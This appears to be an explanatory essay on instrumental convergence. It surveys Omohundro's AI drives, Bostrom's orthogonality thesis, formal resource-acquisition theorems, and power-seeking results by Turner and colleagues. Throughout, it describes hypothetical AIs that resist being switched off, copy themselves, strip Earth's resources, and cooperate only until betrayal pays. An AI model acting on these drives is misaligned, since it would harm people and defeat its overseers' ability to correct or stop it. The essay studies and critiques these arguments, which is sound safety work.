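# Resource seeking by superintelligences with random goals, and why shared drives do not mean shared values

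## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A superintelligence is a system far better than any human or human organisation at choosing actions that achieve its goals. Some philosophers and AI researchers use the thesis to argue that a superintelligence whose goals had nothing to do with human welfare would probably take Earth's matter and energy, including its oceans and sunlight, for its own purposes, even without ill will. Humans also want matter and energy, but on this view, sharing that want would not give a machine human values or a reason to spare what people need.

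Nobody has a superintelligence to observe, so the case relies on argument, and much of that argument depends on what a few terms mean.

### The terms

"Intelligence" in this debate means skill at getting results. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, would prefer the word "efficiency", and describes a superhuman AI as one that could do better research than the best scientist, write more successful novels than the best novelist, and manage better than any executive. He also defines goals by results. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever situation it starts from, making ice cream is one of its goals. In this sense, an AI can "want" something without having feelings.

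A terminal goal, also called a "final goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a terminal goal. *Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online material for a book on superintelligence, compares agents to drivers who have all sorts of destinations but nearly all stop for fuel somewhere. We can expect a driver to stop for fuel without knowing where they are going.

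A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It is used to settle conflicts between goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, mentions a robot that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and so needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent also needs expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a walker rates staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 in either weather, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, leaving it has an expected utility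 of 9, so the walker should leave it.

Omohundro bases his claim that an advanced AI would behave like this on the expected utility theorem of economics. Under this theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can be exploited, losing resources without gaining anything it values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will keep paying fares to travel in that circle for ever. An AI able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is more sceptical of a related argument, that clever bookmakers can drain the money of an agent with incoherent probabilities. He observes that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to remove every incoherence.

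The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. As everyday evidence, Armstrong points to the differing morals of clever people, listing Darwin as humanitarian, Edison as commercially belligerent and Newton as vindictive. This evidence is only suggestive, since all of them had human brains. Bostrom gives examples further from human goals, such as an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely.

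Taken literally, the thesis is false, as Armstrong concedes. A machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to act on, and defends the thesis for the rest. The thesis also leaves open whether some goals are irrational or wicked in a deeper sense. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. That may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is the kind of intelligence at issue. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a machine whichever goal one likes.

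### From Minsky to the paperclip maximiser

The idea predates the terms now used to describe it. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits Minsky with the idea, citing Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine uses up the whole solar system, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him.

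Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls Minsky making a very similar claim in a conversation in about 1990, when Minsky was chairing Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. The infant example is perhaps more useful, because it shows how much bigger a means can become than the end it serves.

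Minsky's example is now dated. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found working with the AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Finding it did not take a planet's worth of resources. This counts for little against the thought experiment, though, which was about a machine that cares about one result and about nothing it might use up on the way, not about how hard the theorem is.

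Omohundro (2007) generalized from such examples in *The Basic AI Drives*, which is usually dated 2008 because it appeared in a conference volume that February. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so a capable chess robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it and to copy itself onto other machines. It also has a reason to gather resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The general premise is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and the goal of playing chess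 includes no concern for whoever has those resources now.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the thesis its present name and worded it more carefully. He wrote that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five such goals.

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future.
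- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's terminal goals as they are: a future self with different goals would work for something else.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning makes for better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: physical projects need material, and mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use.

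Each of these drives has exceptions. An agent might alter its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or pass up knowledge that is not worth the effort of acquiring. Much human accumulation is about status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with no neighbours to impress could still use more resources to think faster and for longer, build backup systems, or strengthen its defences. He calls it entirely unwarranted to assume that such a machine would stop once it had enough computing power to run its own mind. But he allows that agents without easy ways to expand, or with rivals of similar power, may find that acquiring more is not worthwhile.

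The best-known illustration of this claim is the paperclip maximiser, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It appears in 2003 in a paper by Bostrom and in a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine improves itself, resists attempts to divert it, and ends by transforming "first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, in Bostrom's words, quoted in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips were chosen because the goal is so unlikely and carries so little emotional weight, whereas curing cancer or winning a war would bring the reader's hopes and fears into the example.

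### What a "drive" is

Omohundro's word "drive" has caused confusion because it suggests an urge, like hunger, that a better-behaved machine might resist. Bostrom objects that nobody would say the typical adult has a "drive" to file tax returns, although most people file them for good instrumental reasons.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, takes the point further with a parody about plane tickets. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect a ticket to get them there. They have no separate urge to buy tickets, and they buy none when they have nowhere to go. The parody leaves this out and presents the mistaken inference that, since nobody boards a plane without a ticket, everyone on board must be the sort of person who enjoys buying tickets and will probably buy another if offered one.

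In symbols, let U be an agent's utility function and π a policy, meaning a full plan of what to do in each situation. The agent chooses the π that maximises E[U | π], the expected utility given that policy. Let X be the set of all policies that involve gathering resources. Calling resource-gathering convergent means that, for most choices of U, the chosen π is in X. U need not include a term for resources. Arbital notes that adding one could even do harm, since a paperclip maximiser that valued steel for its own sake might keep the steel instead of making paperclips.

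A drive in this sense is therefore a pattern in a planner's choices, and the pattern breaks when following it would make the plan worse. A chess program seems to protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that leads to checkmate. A paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal while the factory could still make useful numbers of paperclips.

The definition also requires more than usefulness. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is useful to someone who wants to go there, but it is a poor choice if another seller charges $400. Showing that a strategy is convergent means showing that, for most goals, no better policy leaves it out. Arbital describes this as plausible for a category as broad as "acquire resources", but much less plausible for "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". The prediction is therefore only that a superintelligence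 would gather matter and energy in some way, for most goals though not all. For example, an agent could have the goal of making paperclips without superconductors, in which case it would not use them.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument about Earth comes apart into five premises and a conclusion, which need quite different kinds of support.

1. The AI has goals and plans well. This is an empirical claim about the systems that developers will in fact build, though Omohundro's appeal to the expected utility theorem is meant to give it some theoretical backing.
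2. Its goals are in effect arbitrary as far as human welfare is concerned. The orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is logically possible, leaves room for such goals; whether real development produces them is an empirical matter. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, and to hit it more or less well. If Anyone Builds It holds that current methods can yield an enormous variety of terminal goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Some versions of the argument speak of goals drawn at random, a phrase that has no exact meaning until someone says from which distribution.
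3. More matter and energy would serve most such goals better. Given a way of counting goals, this is largely a matter of logic and mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares have built a formal model of it. It has a physical premise as well, that computing and acting use up space, time, matter and free energy.
4. Earth's resources are worth taking. This is physical, with some economics. It turns on how much the planet and its sunlight have to offer, what collecting them would cost, and what is available elsewhere.
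5. Nothing in the AI's goals or circumstances holds it back. Two empirical claims share this line. One is about the goals: they contain no concern for people, not even a slight one, and no point at which the machine has enough. The other is about power, namely that nobody can stop the machine and nobody can offer it a bargain worth more than what it could seize.
6. So humans lose what they live on. This follows logically from the rest, given the biological fact that people depend on the very water, land and sunlight that the machine would put to other uses.

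The argument works only if all five premises are true. A reader who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of about one in three. Rejecting one premise would remove this reason for expecting the loss, but it would not show that a superintelligence is safe.

The claim about values is separate and could hold even if several premises failed, because it is a point of logic about means and ends. Arbital treats terminal values and instrumental strategies as different types of thing. A terminal value is part of a utility function, while an instrumental strategy is a feature of the policies that score well under that function. A paperclip maximiser would gather energy, and so would a benevolent superintelligence that wanted to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds, so an observer who saw only the gathering could not tell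 which AI was doing it. Good behaviour doesn't reveal an AI's values either when the AI adopts it as a means. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants decimals of pi and cooperates with people for as long as cooperation brings more decimals. Once it expects to get more by destroying humanity, it stops cooperating, though its goal has not changed.

Evolution has led humans to value for their own sake some things that began as means to other ends. People want knowledge for its own sake, for example, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would seek out only facts that lead to more paperclips. According to Arbital, some ways of developing AI might likewise produce machines that value such things for their own sake. Whether they do is an empirical question, which the logic of means and ends cannot settle.

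## Why would an AI take resources from a place it does not care about?

Even if more matter and energy would help with most goals, an AI might leave Earth alone because it has no interest in what happens here and can find plenty of resources elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their formal model partly to find out under what assumptions that would be true. They admit that the theorems are not difficult, and that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. But the mathematical form makes each assumption explicit, so a critic can remove one and see what changes.

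### The model

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, each region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. A transition function Tᵢ gives the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ), which depends only on its current state and the action there.

Regions affect one another only through resources. The agent has a pool of resources, and at each step it assigns some to each region and keeps the rest. What it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there, though it can always halt without using any resources. Each action then returns some resources, which may be more or fewer than the agent put in. The agent's next pool is what came back plus what it kept.

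"Resource" has a broad meaning here. It includes technologies, because having one makes new actions possible. Resources can also represent space travel to a distant region, where the agent's actions have no effect until it has spent those resources.

A strategy lists all the agent's actions and resource allocations from beginning to end, and it is feasible if the agent never needs resources it does not have. The agent's utility depends only on the final state and is the sum of a separate score for each region, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent knows where every strategy would lead, so it picks the feasible strategy with the highest U without having to consider probabilities.

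The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is a constant. Let h be the region where humans live, and suppose Uₕ is 5 whether h holds a living planet or bare rock. Then h adds 5 to every total and never changes which option scores highest. This indifference gives the agent no wish to harm h or to leave it alone, so any reason to act in h has to come from the effect on other regions.

### Cheap lunches

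An action is null if it returns nothing beyond the resources that went into it. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what it used and at least one returns something extra. A cheap lunch that needs no starting resources is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it. Their definition requires each action to return its inputs within one time step, so the example works only if the steps are long enough for the panels to generate the energy used to make them.

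A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle or already assign to that region. Suppose strategy b has only null actions in region i, and the agent adds a compatible cheap lunch there to make strategy c. By Lemma 1, c is feasible, and U(c) = U(b) if the agent is indifferent to i. The proof works forward through time. Since the lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them all, the agent has at least as much at every step as it would have had under b. It can therefore act exactly as before in the other regions, so they end in the same states, and region i contributes the same constant to U.

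Theorem 1 follows. If b is optimal, c is too, so at least one optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent is indifferent to. A free lunch in that region is enough for this result, because it is compatible with every strategy.

This result is weak because the agent does equally well whether it takes the resources or leaves them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about options in general. Adding options can't lower the best value an agent can reach if the agent gives up nothing to get them, but it won't necessarily raise that value either.

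Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent that is indifferent to region i will still act there. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from i. Suppose some strategy b for those regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in i would supply the extra resources that b needs. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in i. To prove this, let k be the constant score of region i. Following b and taking the cheap lunch gives U(b) + k, while a strategy with only null actions in i gives at most u + k. Since U(b) > u, no strategy with only null actions in i can be optimal.

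The agent takes the resources because they are useful somewhere else, and nothing in its utility function counts against taking them. But a non-null action can be small enough for people to live with. A few solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy Theorem 2.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts results of this kind as plausible but finds them unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He thinks the wider argument needs a result about agents that do care about people to some extent.

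### How much would the agent have to care?

Theorem 3 is about such agents. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores the agent gives to any state of region i. This is the most that the region's fate could matter to it. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy still takes resources from i.

The proof compares the worst case of taking with the best case of abstaining. If the agent takes the resources, the total is at least U(b) + min Uᵢ, even if the region ends in its worst state. Abstaining gives at most u + max Uᵢ, which requires the region to end in its best state. Since max Uᵢ equals min Uᵢ + Δuᵢ, the condition makes the first total larger.

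For example, suppose that resources from h would raise the score of everything else from 100 to 150, and that the agent values a thriving Earth only 20 more than a dead one. The agent takes the resources, because it gains 50 and loses at most 20. It would abstain only if it valued a thriving Earth at least 50 more than a dead one. Even that might not be enough, because an agent that valued it 60 more would still gain if this way of taking the resources did only 30 worth of damage.

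In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that a thing can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His concern for welfare fits into Theorem 3 as a large Δu, but his concern for the rule of law is hard to include. Utility in the model depends only on the final state, so a robbery that leaves no trace in that state does not lower the agent's utility. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that refuses to steal whatever the outcome.

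Thorstad counts such rules among several familiar ways of blocking harmful trade-offs. He also suggests a simple method in which the agent estimates the probability that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, then multiplies the act's utility by that probability or its square. This might well protect people if developers could build it in reliably. We can't learn from the model whether they could, since it takes the agent's goals as given.

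### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply their results to a toy world in which each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, added up over all regions.

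For example, suppose an agent starts with no energy and has access to two regions of three bits each. Region h contains 111 and has weight 0, while region a contains 000 and has weight 1. If the agent spares h, it must find its energy in a. It can burn one bit of a and use the energy to set another to 1, but then it has nothing left to burn for the energy to change the last 0, so the utility is 1. If the agent burns h instead, it gets three units of energy and turns a into 111, for a utility of 3. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 1 and U(b) is 3.

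The agent in this case takes everything from h. More generally, if the other regions contain at least m zeros at the start, every optimal strategy burns all the bits of h or all but one. To see why, suppose two bits of h survived. If a 0 remained in a region with positive weight, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no such 0 remained, the agent must have burned a bit elsewhere, and it would have done better to burn one from h instead.

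Now let h have a positive weight w. The table gives the agent's best utility for each number of bits it might burn in h.

| Bits of h burned | 1s in a at the end | Utility if w = 0 | Utility if w = 0.9 | Utility if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a weight of 0.9, the agent burns one bit of h and keeps two. Theorem 3 does not cover this case because the gain outside h is at most 2, which is less than Δuₕ = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. An agent can therefore still take resources from h when the condition of Theorem 3 fails. With a weight of 2, the agent leaves h alone.

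That last column seems to support Thorstad, who points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from human designers. He thinks designers would naturally give the human region a large weight, and could easily do so. Easily obtained resources would then flow into h instead of out of it.

But h was safe in the table partly because 111 already had the highest possible score. Suppose instead that h reads 010, which is the pattern the humans want, and has weight 2. Region a is again 000 with weight 1. If the agent left h alone, it would get 2 from h and at most 1 from a, for a total of at most 3. It does better by burning two bits of a and using the energy to change the two zeros in h to ones, so that h reads 111 and the utility is 6.

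The agent took nothing from h. It sacrificed most of a for h, and the humans still lost what they wanted. A weight of 2,000 would not have helped them, because the weight multiplies a count of 1s, which they did not care about. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with any positive weight on h leaves at most one 0 there. If two remained, it could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1.

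A different scoring rule would save the pattern. Suppose h is worth W if it reads 010 at the end and nothing otherwise. Sparing h gives W + 1, while burning it gives at most 3, so the agent leaves h alone whenever W is greater than 2. The humans therefore need the agent to value the pattern more than whatever it could gain by burning h.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect real developers to miss the pattern because they think human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that this claim goes beyond the theorems. He is right about that, since the Bit Universe shows the harm a wrong scoring rule would do but gives no evidence about how often developers would end up with one.

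### Every last joule

The theorems establish that the agent takes something, and the Bit Universe is a case in which it takes nearly everything. Arbital gives a general condition that closes the gap. A utility function implies the use of every joule of energy if, for every plan πᵢ, some plan πⱼ uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

E[U | πⱼ] > E[U | πᵢ].

If the energy supply is finite, the condition has to mean that for every plan that leaves some energy unused, there is a better plan that uses more. Suppose the agent's best plan left one joule unused. By the condition, a plan that used that joule would be better, so the first plan was not the best. The proofs about burning bits have the same structure.

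A maximiser ranks plans by expected utility, so it prefers a plan that is better by even a trillionth. Arbital applies this reasoning to four goals. With more energy, a paperclip maximiser can always make a few more clips, a diamond maximiser can make a little more diamond, and a benevolent superintelligence could give a flourishing civilisation slightly longer lives or slightly more people. The fourth goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. This takes almost no energy, but the agent could surround the button with fortresses and store energy for repairs, and using up another star might raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

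The button-presser's utility is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, but the button-presser still has a use for every star. An upper bound on utility, one of Thorstad's suggested fixes, therefore does not protect h by itself if the agent is indifferent to h. A bound could help a good deal if the agent cares about h a little, because the last star adds only 0.0009 and even a small Δuₕ would outweigh that.

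The condition does not hold for every goal. For example, an agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might take only what it needed.

### Taking the assumptions away

The proofs are sound, so the dispute is over their assumptions. In a comment on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the paper, one reader objects that nobody has "proven" instrumental convergence, because it is a claim about the world and a toy model can only show that something like it happens under given rules. The reader still expects it to happen in a wide range of toy models, and thinks we can learn something about reality from this. Tarsney (2025) is more reserved in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for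 predicting what agents will do.

#### Nobody resists

Only one agent in the model makes choices. Other agents can exist in the model's regions, but only as part of the environment, and the agent predicts their reactions perfectly. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson gives people some choices too. His superintelligence places no weight on human welfare and wants zinc that belongs to humans. If people can punish theft severely enough, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc, because it would lose more by stealing than it would gain.

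Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and has no rivals. It can seize everything at once, or it can tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let G be what it gets from seizing everything, T what it gets from the tax in each period, and r what it gets in each later period from people it has already plundered. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. It prefers the tax if

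δ(G − r) ≥ G − T.

With G = 10, T = 4 and r = 1, the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects that a superintelligence would be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and would therefore choose the tax.

For a very patient agent, with δ close to 1, the inequality comes down to whether T is greater than r, that is, whether the region yields more with people working in it than after plunder. Thompson assumes that it does. If machines could run the region better than people, r would be larger, and a patient agent would do better by getting rid of the people.

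Without the assumption that the agent is unopposed, it no longer follows that an agent that takes something will take everything. Theorem 2's conclusion may well still hold, but it becomes almost harmless, because buying zinc is also a non-null action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade for as long as trade brought in more than force, but they deny that this would last once the agent was far stronger than humanity as a whole.

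#### The regions are separate

The model adds up one score per region, but some goals do not divide up that way. For example, an agent might want region a to contain an accurate, up-to-date record of what people in h are doing. The value of a then depends on h, so no single number Δuₕ describes how much the agent cares about h on its own, and Theorem 3 does not apply as stated.

Theorem 2 is more robust because its proof requires only that the agent's utility not change with the state of h, whatever happens elsewhere. The scores of the other regions can depend on one another in any way, so the result about indifferent agents holds even if utility is not a sum. But it is unclear how many goals are indifferent in this stricter sense, because a goal can depend on people indirectly.

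The model's regions are also physically separate, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no such boundaries. If stripping h sends debris into a, or cuts a power line that a depends on, the other regions no longer end in the same states as they would if h were left alone. Lemma 1 then no longer holds, and the agent has to weigh the damage against the gain.

#### The agent knows everything and never breaks

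An agent that picks the best of all feasible strategies must know the laws of physics and the result of every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this assumes near-omniscience, and that their model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited knowledge would start to seize resources. They make the weaker claim that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of resources, a powerful system that roughly maximises would probably do the same if it could work out how. Their agent is also outside the universe it acts on and has no body to lose, so they can represent its death only awkwardly, for example with a rule that its actions stop having any effect once some region enters a certain state.

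*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) takes these points further by picking out three simplifications: the agent knows everything, it is not itself made of resources, and resources never decay. Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, thinks each is harmless alone but that together they hide a serious risk to the agent. A real AI would run on chips, cables and power stations that wear out, and it would have an imperfect map of what it depends on. It would miss out on some resources if it drew the boundary of its own support system too widely, and it might destroy something it could not live without if it drew the boundary too narrowly.

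One of these two mistakes is far worse for the agent than the other, which favours caution. Suppose that raiding h would gain the agent 2 units of utility, and that wrecking a hidden dependency there would lose it 1,000. The raid is then a bad choice if the chance that h contains such a dependency is more than 0.2 percent. Neyer concludes that an AI might end up looking after the people around it because that is the safest policy.

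Neyer's readers were not convinced. Donald Hobson replied that an AI would soon end its reliance on human-made chips, and would hardly destroy the power stations before it had something better. He also thought it inconsistent that Neyer's AI fears exact copies of itself yet trusts humans, whose goals are quite different. Richard Ngo thought the argument was a good one against suddenly killing everybody, but not against gradually automating people away. Neyer welcomed this distinction, and it seems right to me.

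Without perfect knowledge, only the model's prediction about timing fails. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working until it can replace what they do, and we can't use the model to predict how long that would take.

#### Taking pays for itself

The fourth assumption, that a cheap lunch returns at least what it used, is part of the term's definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, says in its announcement *New paper* that the resources must be worth more than what is used to extract them.

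In the Bit Universe, an agent may have no reason to take resources from a region it does not care about if getting there uses too many resources. Suppose again that h is 111 with weight 0 and a is 000 with weight 1, but that the agent must now make a journey before it can burn anything in h. If the journey uses one unit, the agent burns one bit of a to supply it, collects three units from h, and sets the other two bits of a to 1. Its utility is then 2, compared with 1 if it stays at home, so it goes. If the journey uses two units, it has only one bit of a left to set to 1 when it returns. Its utility is 1 either way, so it has no reason to go, even though its values have not changed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that acquiring resources also takes time and may provoke responses that reduce their value.

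Tipler's separate point about abundance has less force in the model, because energy that is easier to obtain elsewhere does not make the energy in h any harder to obtain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore argue that anyone who expects the agent to leave Earth alone must show that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yields. They find that hard to believe of a planet so rich in energy.

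Abundance does affect the order in which the agent takes resources. Suppose it wants to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region with weight 3. It could get the energy by burning a 1 in a region with weight 1 or a 0 in a region with weight 2. It burns the 0, despite that region's higher weight, because a 0 contributes nothing to utility. The final utility is 4, whereas burning the 1 would have left 3. The agent spares the 1 as long as it has idle material to burn instead or has nothing left to improve. Similarly, if raiding h would yield more energy than it uses, abundant energy elsewhere can delay the raid, but it prevents the raid only if the agent runs out of uses for energy before it runs out of easier places to find it.

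## If an AI's goals were drawn at random, would it seek resources?

In the region model, the theorems give an answer only after someone specifies what the agent wants. Another group of researchers assumes no knowledge of the goals and asks what most possible agents would do. A very small example shows how this approach works and where it can go wrong.

A machine can go left or right. Going left leads to outcome 1, and going right leads to a choice between outcomes 2 and 3. If we know nothing about the machine's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The machine goes right if its favourite is outcome 2 or 3, so it goes right with probability 2/3, even if it doesn't enjoy having a choice.

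Now suppose outcome 1 is a room in which the machine can play any one of four tunes. If each tune counts as a separate outcome, there are six possible favourites, four of them on the left, and the machine goes right with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that the room counts as one outcome, and that outcomes 2 and 3 differ only in the colour of a lamp, so we count them as one too. The probability is then 1/2. The building is the same in all three cases, so not knowing the machine's goals doesn't give us a probability until we decide which differences it might care about.

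### Four ways to draw a goal

Tarsney considers utility functions that give each of a finite number of outcomes a value from 0 to 1. He calls an agent random if it maximises expected utility and its utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties.

- Symmetric: exchanging utilities between outcomes gives a function that is exactly as likely. For three outcomes, the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 are as likely as 0, 1 and 0.5.
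- Regular: every region of possible utility functions that has some volume also has some probability, so the distribution excludes no kind of goal beforehand.
- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that every outcome has the same utility is zero. An agent with such a function would in effect have no goals.

Tarsney's agents break ties at random. At the fork, every agent of this kind goes right with probability exactly 2/3, whatever the shape of the distribution. Without the third property, agents that cared about nothing would choose at random, which would move the probability towards 1/2.

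Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a count instead in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from any reward function, which gives each state of the world a number, and list every way of reassigning those numbers among the states. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if it is true at least as often as its reverse in every such list. With rewards of 5, 1 and 0 at the fork, there are six assignments, and going right is best in four of them. Each assignment counts equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier in practice.

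In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assigns a random degree of satisfaction to each complete way the world could go. These degrees all have the same expected value, are symmetrically distributed around it, and are independent of one another. A complete world includes the agent's own acts, so a machine that wants digits of pi may also dislike interrupting the calculation to collect atoms. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means we can't infer anything about how much an agent values a world with a million and one paperclips from how much it values a world with a million.

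Arbital's definition draws goals from all programs of 20 to 1,000 bits in a simple language, keeping those that work as utility functions and are regular enough for an agent to plan with. A strategy counts as convergent if it appears that at least 90 percent of these functions would lead to it. This draw is not symmetric, because a program that counts paperclips can be short, while a function that gives 10,000 outcomes unrelated scores nearly always needs far more than 1,000 bits. Goals drawn this way therefore tend to give similar outcomes similar scores. The disadvantage is that people have to judge whether a strategy reaches 90 percent, because nobody can check every program.

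### Why random agents keep their options open

The agent in Turner and colleagues' model moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and let V*(s, γ) be the highest discounted total that the agent can get starting from s. The power of a state is then

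POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps the figure finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move to another state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws.

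The main proof pairs reward functions. If a function makes going left strictly better at the fork, swapping its rewards for outcomes 1 and 2 gives a partner function that makes going right strictly better. Different functions have different partners, so at least as many functions favour right as left. The functions that make outcome 3 the best also favour going right, and this swap produces none of them, so more functions favour right than left. The same pairing works in larger environments if the agent's possible futures on the right include a relabelled copy of its possible futures on the left, and if it has no other way into either side.

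Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions make it best not to settle for ever in any one given state. Shutdown is often such a state. If it were one of 1,000 states where the agent could settle, each equally likely to be the best, only one random reward function in 1,000 would favour permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man without its usual scoring. A player who walks into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, though few of them resemble the real scoring.

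But the most powerful position is not always the best place to go. In another of their examples, the agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The northern state leads to three places where the agent can settle, and the north-eastern state leads to two of them. Going north is a detour to those two, so an agent with random goals goes north only if the third place is the best, which has a probability of 1/3. Gathering resources can be a similar detour if the agent can already achieve its goals with what it has.

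The definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. One possible policy is to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery because they could choose that ticket. Turner and colleagues offer a version for limited agents, who gain power by learning what their actions do.

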